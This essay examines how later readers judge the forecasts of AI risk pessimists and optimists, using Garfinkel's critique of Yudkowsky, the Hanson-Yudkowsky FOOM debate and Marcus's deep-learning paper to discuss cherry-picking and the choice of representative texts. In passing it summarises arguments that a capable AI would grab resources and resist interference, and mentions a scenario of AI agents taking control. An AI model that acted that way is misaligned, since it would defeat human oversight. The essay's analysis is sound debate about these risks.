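# Choosing which texts represent AI risk pessimists and optimists when judging their predictions

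## How an old text becomes a verdict on a camp

For more than two decades, writers have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and over how soon and how suddenly it would arrive. Much of the argument dates from before 2020, when nobody could check it against a machine that writes programs or holds a long conversation. Now that AI has improved so much, people go back to the old texts to judge who predicted correctly. They usually conclude that one whole side was right, either the people who worried or their critics, but that conclusion depends a good deal on which texts they choose.

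In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making very capable AI safe. In one post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he expected some AI to leap far past everything around it within "weeks or hours". He pictured a small team that finds a few deep insights and, working in a basement, builds a program able to rewrite itself. He also guessed that a desktop computer of the day could run a mind about as clever as a human's. A reader who now sees large companies training AI on vast banks of processors and releasing one somewhat better model after another might conclude that Yudkowsky was wrong and his critics were closer. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) draws much the same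 conclusion from these posts.

Another reader begins with *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), in which the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". Deep learning feeds examples to a neural network with many layers and adjusts the connections inside it until it gives the right outputs. As far as Marcus could tell, the technique had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Chatbots, which are deep-learning systems, now answer such questions routinely. This reader decides that the doubters were wrong and that the people who took powerful AI seriously all along, including Yudkowsky, foresaw the present.

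Both readers quoted accurately, but each picked one text and let it stand for a camp. A camp is a set of authors who share a view on AI risk, whether or not they saw themselves as a group. A text or author that stands for a whole camp is an exemplar. The corpus is the set of texts that a judge actually uses as evidence of what a camp predicted, and here each reader's corpus is a single text. The readers draw attributed predictions from these texts. An attributed prediction is a forecast that a later reader assigns to an author or a camp, whether the author stated it outright or the reader inferred it. The verdict is the judgement, after the event, of which camp's attributed predictions fared better.

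### The camps

Pessimists held that advanced AI would probably, or quite possibly, cause a catastrophe unless somebody solved hard problems first. Judges most often quote Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the worry to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, gave it credibility among AI researchers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shared the worry but expected events to unfold more gradually.

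Much of the later dispute is about two ideas from this camp. Yudkowsky called the leap in a single AI's ability FOOM. Suppose an AI uses some algorithm to store and retrieve its memories, and its programmers ask it to design a better one. If it succeeds, it can install the improvement in itself and tackle the next problem with a better mind. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this to reinvesting interest. Someone who spends the interest on a bond collects money at a steady rate, so the total after time *t* is *y = mt*, but using the interest to buy more bonds makes the total grow in proportion to itself, *dy/dt = my*, which gives the exponential curve *y = e^(mt)*. He claimed that such a loop should either fizzle out or run away, and that a gentle course in between would take an unlikely coincidence, but he did not claim that an AI would follow that particular curve. A judge can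 separately score two parts of FOOM, that the rise is fast and that it is local, meaning it happens inside one AI and not across the economy. Most objectors disputed the speed, while Hanson disputed the locality.

The speed of AI's rise affects what people could do about the danger. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explained that a slow rise leaves time to test weaker systems, see how they behave and involve governments. If the rise is fast, there is no time for trial and error, so the theory of how to make AI safe has to be ready beforehand.

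The other idea is value specification, the problem of writing down or pointing to a function that ranks outcomes as humans would. People still disagree about which part of that problem MIRI's writers thought was hard.

The word "optimist" covers two largely unrelated views. Capability sceptics expected AI to progress slowly or existing methods to stall. Marcus is the usual example. François Chollet, a Google engineer who created a popular neural-network library, is another candidate because he wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. Alignment optimists expected that capable AI would be fairly easy to make safe, or that it would arrive in manageable steps. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, regarded safety as an ordinary engineering constraint, like aircraft safety. Hanson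 is also in this group, because he expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, with many parties improving together.

A person can hold either view without the other. Marcus wrote almost nothing in his paper about whether a truly capable AI would be safe. Fears of an apocalypse seemed to him like science fiction "for now", and he most feared that researchers would get stuck refining a limited kind of model. A pessimist could cite several of the limits he listed: nobody can see why a network gives its answer, small changes to an input can fool it, and engineers cannot guarantee how it will behave in new circumstances. LeCun is the reverse case, since he spent his career building the technology Marcus doubted.

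The distinction between capability sceptics and alignment optimists matters because the same event can count against one view and not the other. When deep-learning systems became highly capable, that was evidence against the capability sceptics, but it left open whether such systems would be easy to make safe. An alignment optimist could have predicted all of that progress. A judge who classes both groups as "optimists" will treat a failed forecast about capability as a failed forecast about safety, and will wrongly credit the pessimists. A judge can make the same mistake about pessimists, since one who underestimated deep learning was not necessarily wrong about the danger.

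Some people are hard to classify as pessimists or optimists. Christiano's concern about AI risk makes him a pessimist, but he is close to the alignment optimists in expecting AI's rise to be gradual. He still gave a fast rise about a one-in-three chance. Hanson's label depends on what "doom" means. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, put Hanson's probability of doom at under 1 per cent. A commenter replied that if doom means human extinction, Hanson had said about 30 per cent within a year of human-level AI.

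### Four steps from text to verdict

To reach a verdict on a camp from an old text, a judge has to establish that the text makes the claim, that its author believed it, that the camp shared that belief, and that the claim turned out to be true. People rarely address these points separately, and each requires the judge to make a choice.

**The text contains the claim.** The judge chooses which passage to use and how to paraphrase it. Nine of the ten headings under which Marcus listed the limits of deep learning include the words "thus far". He also wrote that deep learning was not likely to disappear, nor should it, and that it would need other techniques alongside it to reach human-like general intelligence. If a judge reads him as predicting that deep learning would stall, the prediction looks badly wrong. If the judge reads him as predicting that deep learning alone would not be enough,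 the verdict depends on what counts as "alone" in a system that also runs searches and calls on other programs. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus objected to the harsher reading and called deep learning "a terrific tool" for some kinds of problems. But his hedges only partly protect him, because one of the least hedged claims in the original paper, that common-sense problems essentially lie outside deep learning's proper scope, has aged badly.

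Yudkowsky's posts pose the opposite difficulty, since they contain few numbers to score. He wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that no mathematics could numerically predict the path of a hard takeoff, and that he would stick to qualitative predictions. Anyone who wants to score him has to supply the numbers or take them from his passing remarks.

Judging people by an old text assumes that they believed what they wrote. But people change their minds, and they also write things that are stronger or narrower than what they think. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, so a judge who uses that work as evidence of his mature view needs a reason for doing so. In the 2008 debate, he complained that Hanson's summary of his position described only one of several scenarios he had in mind. Garfinkel noted that Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 per cent in the early 2010s,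 although his public writing from those years tended to present the case as close to decisive. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who objected to Garfinkel's post in the comments, described one way such gaps arise. Some people report what their own model of the world implies, and others report what they believe after taking into account everyone who disagrees. The same sentence can therefore express a stronger belief from one writer than from another, and readers can't tell the difference from the text alone.

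**The camp shared the view.** The exemplar is meant to establish this, but a stray quotation can put a person in the wrong camp. Marcus opened his paper with a line from Geoffrey Hinton, probably the most famous pioneer of deep learning, and named him among the leading figures who had "begun to imply" that a wall was near. Hinton had told an interviewer that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections. A judge who drew up the list of capability sceptics from Marcus's quotations would therefore include Hinton. But wanting a better way to train networks is different from expecting the whole approach to stall.

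Yudkowsky's picture of AI being developed in a basement raises the same question for the pessimists, of whether one author's failed prediction counts against the whole camp. Garfinkel thought this picture had fared poorly, but he still gave AI a low-to-middling single-digit percentage chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and thought the danger deserved extremely serious attention. His own concern clearly doesn't depend on the picture being right. Yet he also argued that a sudden rise in AI capabilities was arguably the central premise of the classic case for AI risk, as both Bostrom and Yudkowsky presented it. If he is right, the failure of Yudkowsky's picture counts partly against the camp as well.

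Nobody can yet score the pessimists' central claim, because the catastrophe has not happened and Yudkowsky placed FOOM only "at some point" in AI's development. Judges therefore turn to side predictions, such as those about computing power, and must decide which ones matter and which events to test them against. 1a3orn asked which debater's believers would have been more surprised by later events. That is a sensible test, but the answer depends on which event a judge picks. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a well-designed AI could do without most of humanity's accumulated knowledge. 1a3orn countered with GPT-4, a language model that learned from a large share of everything humans have written, and concluded that neither debater had won on this point.

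Even a preference for clear outcomes skews the choice of text. Garfinkel defended his use of old examples by saying that their outcomes are less ambiguous than those of recent ones. He is right, but a judge who follows this rule will tend to pick an author's earliest writing, which contains the views the author is most likely to have abandoned.

A judge can be fairly confident in each step and still reach a verdict that more likely than not depends on a mistaken one. Suppose the judge is 80 per cent sure that the text contains the claim, and equally sure of each of the three further steps, given the ones before it. The probability that all four steps are right is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

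### What people do with the verdict

People usually examine old texts about AI risk to decide whom to defer to, since most people cannot assess the arguments for themselves. Garfinkel wrote his post because Yudkowsky had begun to say in public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and newcomers in particular seemed to be taking this on trust. He advised readers to give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

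Others have used track records to argue for more trust. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls doubting in 2015 that anyone could reason their way to conclusions about such distant technology, but now finds that the speculation "turned out to work shockingly well". Asterisk magazine's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) revisits a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of a widely read scenario in which AI agents take control from humanity. The interviewer calls the 2021 forecast "frighteningly accurate" before turning to what he expects next. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines the record of one of the best-known critics of AI.

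The answer can affect where large sums of money go. A commenter on Garfinkel's post considered a donor choosing between AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to destroy humanity anyway, preventing extinction by pandemic matters in only one world out of 10,000, so its value falls by a factor of 10,000. If the chance of doom from AI is below 50 per cent, the value falls by less than half, so the donor's choice of estimate can change the value of pandemic prevention several thousandfold.

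Ngo objected to judging thinkers by their record of hits and misses. He argued that those who break new ground will have mixed records, and that most of those with clean records have never made a big claim. He would defer to Yudkowsky on which ideas to take seriously, but correct his probabilities for overconfidence. Garfinkel answered that being unusually innovative doesn't mean a thinker's probabilities deserve unusual weight. His position seems stronger for the donor's purposes, since the donor needs a probability. But Ngo was right that scoring people by their published predictions favours those who published few, and careful reading can't remove that bias.

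## Cherry-picked lists of failed predictions

People who doubt a forecaster often publish a list of predictions that failed. Every item may be accurate, but the reader still needs to know how the critic chose them. Cherry-picking means choosing predictions based on how they turned out. The test is whether the critic would have included the same prediction if it had come true.

An honest critic selects predictions by something other than their outcome, such as topic or importance. The critic might collect every date an author gave for human-level AI, or every belief on which the author staked a career, and report hits and misses alike. The resulting list may be very unflattering without being cherry-picked. It can be hard for readers to tell how a list was chosen. If a critic notices that an author did badly on dates, and only then decides to write about dates, the critic has chosen by outcome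 even though the list seems to follow a topic. A critic can also cherry-pick without meaning to, because a spectacular failure is often easier to remember than a dull success.

### Garfinkel's six examples

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He labelled his examples "cherry-picked" in their heading. He said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky, that he hadn't fully read some of the works, and that there was about a 50 per cent chance he would later want to correct something. He conceded in a footnote that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits to it, but he hoped it was fair in this case because Yudkowsky already enjoys great respect and often points to his own successes.

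Garfinkel considered two of the examples fairly clear failures. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would probably arrive suddenly and by default wipe out humanity. He guessed it would come no later than 2010. As Garfinkel understood it, this fear was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute at first aimed to build a superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to produce an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also planned its own programming language, Flare, which it promised would solve problems no other language realistically could.

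Garfinkel considered three more examples open to dispute. One was the basement picture from the debate with Hanson. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky, when pressed, had suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Yudkowsky's actual reply, given in a footnote, was that the figure didn't sound right except for the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology, and that some years of slower improvement would come first. Garfinkel thought the forecast would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, which seems right, but he put the milder version only in the footnote.

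He also faulted Yudkowsky for treating the early arguments for AI risk as nearly conclusive, and for relying on "coherence arguments". These start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a person whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. Some people inferred from this that a very intelligent AI would pursue a goal single-mindedly, and so would grab resources and resist interference. Yudkowsky gave an argument of this type at the start of an introductory talk in 2016. Garfinkel agreed with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that the theorem implies little about how AI will behave.

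The remaining example was not a forecast. Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had written about his early mistakes, but Garfinkel remembered those essays as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about misaligned AI, not why his forecasts had failed.

The list therefore has six headings but only two forecasts that had clearly failed, and Yudkowsky made both by 2001.

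### How Garfinkel chose them

After a long argument in the comments, Garfinkel explained where the examples came from. Some years earlier he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He came away with the impression that at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided his work. He set out to list those beliefs and took the first ones that came to mind, but then realised he couldn't show they were the main ones. He thought they were very plausibly a biased sample, and that he might want to add some more positive examples. A thorough count would have taken more time than he wanted, so he dropped any claim that the examples were representative and called them cherry-picked. He regretted leaving this explanation out of the original post.

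By this account, the list began as an honest selection of beliefs that had guided someone's career. Such beliefs are important whether or not they came true, and a critic could list all of them. But Garfinkel also wanted newcomers to see the negative side of the record. He picked from memory after years of thinking the record was worse than its reputation, so failures would tend to come to mind first.

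Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, also pointed out that Garfinkel still referred in his reflections to a dramatic prediction at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, even though the two clear failures came from the same early stage.

### The objections

Habryka disliked almost everything about the post, including its title, which he thought promised an unbiased analysis of how far to defer to Yudkowsky. He suggested "against Yudkowsky on AI Risk estimates" instead. Garfinkel replied that he had picked a bland title to make the discussion less heated, which might have been a mistake, and that the introduction and headings made the one-sidedness plain. They did, but the conclusion was a problem because advice on how much weight to give Yudkowsky compared with other people needs evidence about those other people. Garfinkel later accepted that it would be fair to call his central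 thesis "importantly under-supported". He said that in a second version he would either defend the advice properly or offer the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

Habryka also claimed that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. He compared the nanotechnology example to digging up an old school essay, and gave examples of his own teenage beliefs, such as that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. If he was right, the list doesn't distinguish Yudkowsky from the people a reader might trust instead. Garfinkel thought the point deserved reflection but rejected the comparison, because few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation and spend years on the problem. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar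 to Yudkowsky's present one about AI. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that acting on an unusual belief deserves more credit than holding it and doing nothing.

Critics can reasonably choose examples that resemble the current claim, since the resemblance doesn't depend on whether the predictions came true. But they should then include all of Yudkowsky's warnings about technologies that might soon destroy humanity. Bensinger counted two, one about nanotechnology and one about AI. The nanotechnology forecast failed and the AI forecast is still open, so the fair sample contains one resolved case.

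Any list of past extinction forecasts will consist entirely of failures, however honestly the critic compiled it, because nobody would survive to record a success. Survival still counts as evidence against the forecaster. One commenter argued that it shouldn't, but another asked readers to imagine being tied up in a room with a friend, Eli, who is 99 per cent sure that a device in the corner is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. After 12 hours without an explosion, anyone would doubt Eli. The first commenter conceded the point but was still uneasy that such a forecaster can lose credit but never gain it.

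In the thread, Shah explained that he rejected only the argument that intelligence, by way of the theorem, leads to a dangerous pursuit of goals. He had more sympathy for the argument that people will build AI to achieve things, that such systems will probably keep their goals separate from their beliefs, and that a system with bad goals would be dangerous. He thought most listeners would take the weaker argument from the 2016 talk, but that a speaker with the better one in mind might have given the same talk. Garfinkel said he would add caveats to the example of the talk or drop it. He would also reword his discussion of a sudden rise in AI's abilities to make clear that he was criticizing unjustified confidence in the 2000s and that experts still disagreed.

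Garfinkel stood by his charge that Yudkowsky hadn't learned from his record. Habryka had called the charge incoherent because Yudkowsky had disowned the two failures and still believed the disputed claims, so he had no mistake to admit in those claims. Habryka's logic is sound for the disputed claims. For the two failures, Garfinkel wanted more than a disavowal. He wanted Yudkowsky to say what he had learned from a false alarm about extinction before raising another alarm.

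Ngo's objection that this kind of scoring favours people who say little applies especially to a list of failures, because it leaves out the hits. An author who makes 400 predictions and gets 95 per cent right leaves a critic about 20 failures to find, while one who makes ten and gets half right leaves about five. A critic could fill the same short list from either record, and more easily from the better forecaster's. Ngo feared a spiral in which people defer to cautious figures who are themselves deferring to others, while original thinkers lose all influence. Garfinkel denied that originality makes a thinker's probabilities reliable, and noted that some people are early only because they are overconfident. That may answer Ngo's concern about deference, but a count of failures still isn't meaningful without a count of predictions.

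### What five failures are worth

A commenter on Garfinkel's post illustrated the problem with a hypothetical woman, Alice, whom everyone considers very moral. Someone hires an investigator to find bad things she has done and publishes the results. The commenter had never thought Alice was perfect and might have expected worse, in which case the list should improve her reputation. To judge the list, a reader would want to know how hard the investigator looked, how much an investigator would normally find, and how much good Alice had done.

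Suppose an author has made 40 checkable predictions and a critic publishes five that failed. The reader wants to know whether the author is right 80 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent. The author would have about eight failures at the higher rate and about 20 at the lower, so a critic who searches for five will probably find them either way. If each prediction succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least five failures exist is about 0.92 at the higher rate and almost exactly 1 at the lower. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the lower rate, is therefore about 1.08. A reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower one at 52 per cent.

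Now suppose the critic drew five predictions at random and all five had failed. The chance of this is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for the better forecaster and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, for the worse one. The second chance is about 98 times the first, so the same reader should be 99 per cent sure of the lower rate.

The five failures could count in the author's favour. If the critic checked all 40 predictions and found only five failures, the author was right about the other 35, which is overwhelming evidence for the higher hit rate.

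| How the critic arrived at five failures | Chance if the author is right 80% of the time | Chance if the author is right 50% of the time | What the list supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the 40 until five turned up | 0.92 | nearly 1 | 50%, by 1.08 to 1 |
| Drew five at random, and all had failed | 0.00032 | 0.031 | 50%, by 98 to 1 |
| Checked all 40 and found only five | 0.085 | 0.0000006 | 80%, by about 140,000 to 1 |

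A list made by searching for failed predictions is still useful because it sets a minimum number of failures. An author who is right 95 per cent of the time has only about a 5 per cent chance of making five or more errors in 40 predictions, so a list of five should give pause to a reader who thinks the author hardly ever errs. Garfinkel said he kept encountering the idea that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record. His examples were useful to people who believed that, even though he had picked them for being bad, but they are much less useful to a reader who already thought the record was mixed.

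Garfinkel's label usefully warned readers not to treat his examples as a random sample. His later account of how he searched helped more, because it showed the likely direction of bias in his memory. But he never said how many predictions he had passed over, and probably didn't know. Readers who know a list is biased can't tell how much to discount it without a count of the other claims made by the author being judged, including the correct ones.

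Disclosure also can't settle whether a listed prediction failed. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human level was 2020. One commenter quoted this as a bad prediction. Another called it a good one, arguing that if 2020 was Yudkowsky's middle estimate, he probably gave a substantial chance to the following decade, while nearly everyone else would have given it almost none. 2020 passed without any such AI, so the date was wrong, but the dismissive view of the time has held up worse.

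Other items can't be checked against later events. Another commenter wanted to add Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident about this, but said it wasn't a matter of track record, because nothing had happened since that could show who was right.

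### Lists of successes

Authors also select by outcome when they list the predictions they got right. In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he had done better than Hanson in their debate, judging by later events, and that his early judgement of AI's importance had held up better than most early thinking in effective altruism. The same arithmetic applies to lists of successes. An author who is wrong 80 per cent of the time still has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least five of 40 predictions right, and could list only those.

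A month before Garfinkel's post, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) objected to remarks like these in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto999 first wrote that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Daniel Kokotajlo thought this was unfair, because he had expected a quotation in which Yudkowsky said so and found only milder remarks, including some mockery of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts. Jotto999 accepted that the paraphrase was too strong and changed "claimed" to "implied".

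The mockery concerned Gato, a DeepMind system that could both chat and play video games. When it appeared in 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimates of when AI would pass a certain milestone much earlier, and Yudkowsky thought they should have seen it coming. One of those forecasters explained that the question required a single system to handle both language and games. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build one soon, and when someone did, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. His error was partly about what researchers would choose to work on, so it is weaker evidence of a poor grasp of AI than Yudkowsky's remarks suggested.

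*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* opens with an imaginary financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, insists that nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit whenever the market falls. The post argues that to earn prestige as a forecaster, a person must register forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson has been on record since 2008, which counts in its favour, but it contains few probabilities and people still argue over what its claims meant. In the comments, Zack Davis gave a clear case of a failed prediction by Hanson, then warned against drawing strong conclusions from such cases. He argued that anyone can explain afterwards why events fit their own worldview better, and that this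 is hardly more difficult than rationalising the worldview in the first place.

The choice of opponent also matters. Christiano thought Hanson's forecasts of when AI would arrive looked "particularly crazy", so doing better than Hanson on that subject is a low bar. He thought Yudkowsky looked quite bad on other parts of the debate, which he considered comparably important. Even if Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on the parts he has in mind, that is little evidence of how good his forecasts were.

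Yudkowsky's defenders most often cited his early warning that AI might be dangerous, which many researchers now share. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed his work since about 2003, argued that the field of AI safety would not exist without him, and that this should count heavily in his favour. The warning is strong evidence that he noticed something important, but other people's agreement doesn't resolve it as a forecast, and it remains unresolved. Garfinkel imagined someone who in 2020 put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would raise their own estimates, though to nowhere near 50 per cent. The person who gave the warning would have moved opinion in the right direction but might still have been far too confident.

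Bensinger saw a double standard in how people used the two posts. He argued that if vague successes can't count towards Yudkowsky's track record, equally vague failures can't count against it. Jotto999 thought it reasonable to point out apparent errors by someone who implies that he has been forecasting well. Both are right, since a list of failures can rebut a claim to have forecast well without measuring the forecaster's overall accuracy. Combining a list of successes with a list of failures doesn't produce a fair sample either. If an author's admirers list five successes out of 40 predictions and the critics list five failures, 30 predictions remain uncounted, and the author may have been right anywhere from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent of the time.

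## The strongest, the typical and the most influential text

Most people who judge a camp pick one text that seems to sum it up and compare that text with what happened, rather than counting the camp's predictions. This can be reasonable, since nobody has time to read everything, but the judge has to know what the text represents. It might be the strongest case anyone made for the view, a fair picture of what most members believed, or the text that people read before they acted, but it is rarely all three.

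The strongest text helps a judge decide whether the view was defensible, because a view whose best case fails probably has little to support it. The judge needs a typical text, one that expresses what most members expected, to find out whether the camp as a group foresaw events. The most influential text matters when the question is what people acted on, for instance when they chose careers or gave money.

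Judges go wrong when they answer one of these questions with a text suited to another. Suppose someone asks whether donors were wise to fund research on the assumption that a single AI would leap ahead within weeks. A defender replies that Christiano had a more careful argument for worrying about AI, which needed no such leap. This helps show that the worry was defensible, but if the donors had read Yudkowsky and not Christiano, they may still have funded the wrong research. A critic can make the reverse mistake by showing that the donors relied on a poor argument and concluding that AI was never dangerous.

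People also mistake a famous text for a typical one. Someone could dismiss AI risk in 2018 without expecting deep learning to stall, so Marcus's paper can't show what most doubters expected, however often people quote it. Similarly, readers of a popular book may accept its warning but ignore its timetable.

### Straw men, weak men and steel men

Philosophers who study argument have names for several of these substitutions. Attacking a straw man means attributing to an opponent a worse argument than the one they made, and then refuting it. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a second form of the fallacy. As Ribeiro (2008) summarised the difference in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, the critic misstates a particular argument in the representation form, while in the selection form the critic picks a relatively weak opponent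 and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is as a whole, even if every quotation is accurate.

The target in the selection form is now usually called a "weak man". Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, also described a hollow man, a silly position that the critic invents and attributes to nobody in particular, often with the words "some say". A writer who claims that "some people" thought computers would never hold a conversation has created a hollow man if nobody thought so.

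Scott Alexander made the term "weak man" familiar to many people who argue about AI. In *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014), he defined it as a terrible argument that only a few unrepresentative people hold, and that someone has made prominent because it is easy to defeat. His example was an atheist who argues against religion by attacking the Westboro Baptist Church, an American group that pickets soldiers' funerals. The church is real and the atheist may describe it correctly, but Alexander objected that such attacks change which members people picture when they think of the group. He also thought that people who have seen a bad argument for an idea defeated are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they hear a much better argument for it. If he is right, a reader who first meets the pessimists through Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast about nanotechnology may be less open to Stuart Russell's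 arguments.

Attacking a weak argument isn't always unfair. Aikin and Casey thought it could be useful to refute a bad argument that many people believe, as long as the critic doesn't infer that the opposition has nothing better. In their view, the fallacy is using the weak argument to end the discussion or to make the opponents look incompetent. Alexander also thought that someone whose windows the Westboro Baptists had broken should be able to complain about them without first surveying the world's religions.

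It can also be fair to criticize a weak text if many people relied on it. Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's failures because newcomers were deferring to Yudkowsky, so pointing out that other pessimists had better records would not have answered his concern. A reader who used the same list to dismiss Russell would be making a weak-man argument.

### Improving an argument that someone else made

The opposite practice is to improve an opponent's argument before answering it. Most people call the result a steel man, though Aikin and Casey call it an iron man. They argue that people are more likely to reach the truth when they argue against the strongest opponent, and that anyone who can't find such an opponent may have to construct one. They add that charitable reading helps people whose interests usually get overlooked, and that teachers use it to show students how a half-formed objection could be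 developed. Someone deciding today whether to worry about AI has good reason to look for the best version of each argument, whoever first thought of it.

A judge of past predictions needs to care whether anyone made the improved argument at the time. If nobody did, giving a camp credit for it puts a forecast on the record that no member offered.

Charity to one side can also be unfair to the other. Aikin and Casey illustrated this with a television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a leading Republican in Congress, how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had, and his spokesperson interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, though she was right. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70 to 28 per cent under Reagan. That was a much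 better claim than Cantor's, but Stahl hadn't questioned it, and the defence made her look as if she had missed the point. Aikin and Casey concluded that improving an argument is a fallacy when it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

The same thing can easily happen to Hanson. A sympathetic reader of the 2008 debate might restate FOOM as the claim that AI will speed up AI research throughout the industry, which is easier to defend than a program rewriting itself in a basement. But this restatement leaves out the idea Hanson mainly objected to, that the leap would happen inside one AI. His objection then looks irrelevant, and Yudkowsky gets credit for something close to what Hanson himself believed.

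When a sentence is ambiguous, the judge may reasonably be charitable and choose the more sensible reading. This charity does not extend to adding a premise that the author rejected or never considered. To tell the two apart, the judge can check whether the author wrote the improved version before the events that made it look good.

### Why the best text makes a camp look better

Using only real texts avoids invented arguments, but a judge can still go wrong by choosing the strongest one. Judges who know how events turned out will tend to find texts that match the outcome more perceptive. Suppose a camp produced ten equally well-argued texts, five expecting AI's abilities to rise suddenly and five expecting a gradual rise, and the rise is gradual. If the outcome doesn't affect the judge's ratings, the highest-rated text is equally likely to come from either group, but hindsight makes it more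 likely to be one that expected a gradual rise.

Suppose that knowing the outcome adds one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average) to a judge's ratings of the five texts that expected a gradual rise. If the ratings otherwise vary independently and follow a bell curve, one of those five will get the top rating about 86 per cent of the time. The judge will then probably report that the camp's best thinkers saw a gradual rise coming, although half of its texts said the opposite. This is selection by outcome, as in a list of failures, but it is harder to notice because the judge sincerely believes they are rating the arguments. Opinions from the time, such as which text critics in 2015 found hardest to answer, have their own faults, but nobody could have adjusted them to fit what happened later.

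Even a judge with no hindsight would face a second bias, because the best of a large set tends to be better than the best of a small one. Suppose texts in two camps are equally good on average and their quality follows the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write Φ(*x*) for the chance that a single text scores below *x*. The chance that all *n* texts in a camp score below *x* is then Φ(*x*)ⁿ. This gives the distribution of the camp's best score, whose average is

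*E*(best of *n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all possible scores. For five texts the answer is about 1.16, and for 50 it is about 2.25. The larger camp's best text will therefore be, on average, more than one standard deviation better than the smaller camp's, although neither camp writes better than the other. The best of all 55 texts will come from the larger camp 50 times out of 55, or 91 per cent of the time. Even if the larger camp's average were a full standard deviation lower, its best text would still come out slightly ahead on average, by 1.25 to 1.16.

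People who thought the danger from AI was small often didn't bother to write about it. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel noted that many people had dismissed the case for worrying, but very few sceptical experts had written down, point by point, where they disagreed with it. Comparing the best text on each side would therefore partly measure who had taken the trouble to write.

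On the same assumptions, the worst of 50 texts also lies about 2.25 standard deviations below the average and the worst of five only 1.16 below, so a judge can most easily find a weak man in the camp that wrote the most. Both figures hold only if the texts are independent, and these weren't. Garfinkel described the pessimist literature as mostly Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces with very similar concerns. Fifty texts that repeat one another give a judge far fewer than 50 chances of finding a good argument.

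### Testing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

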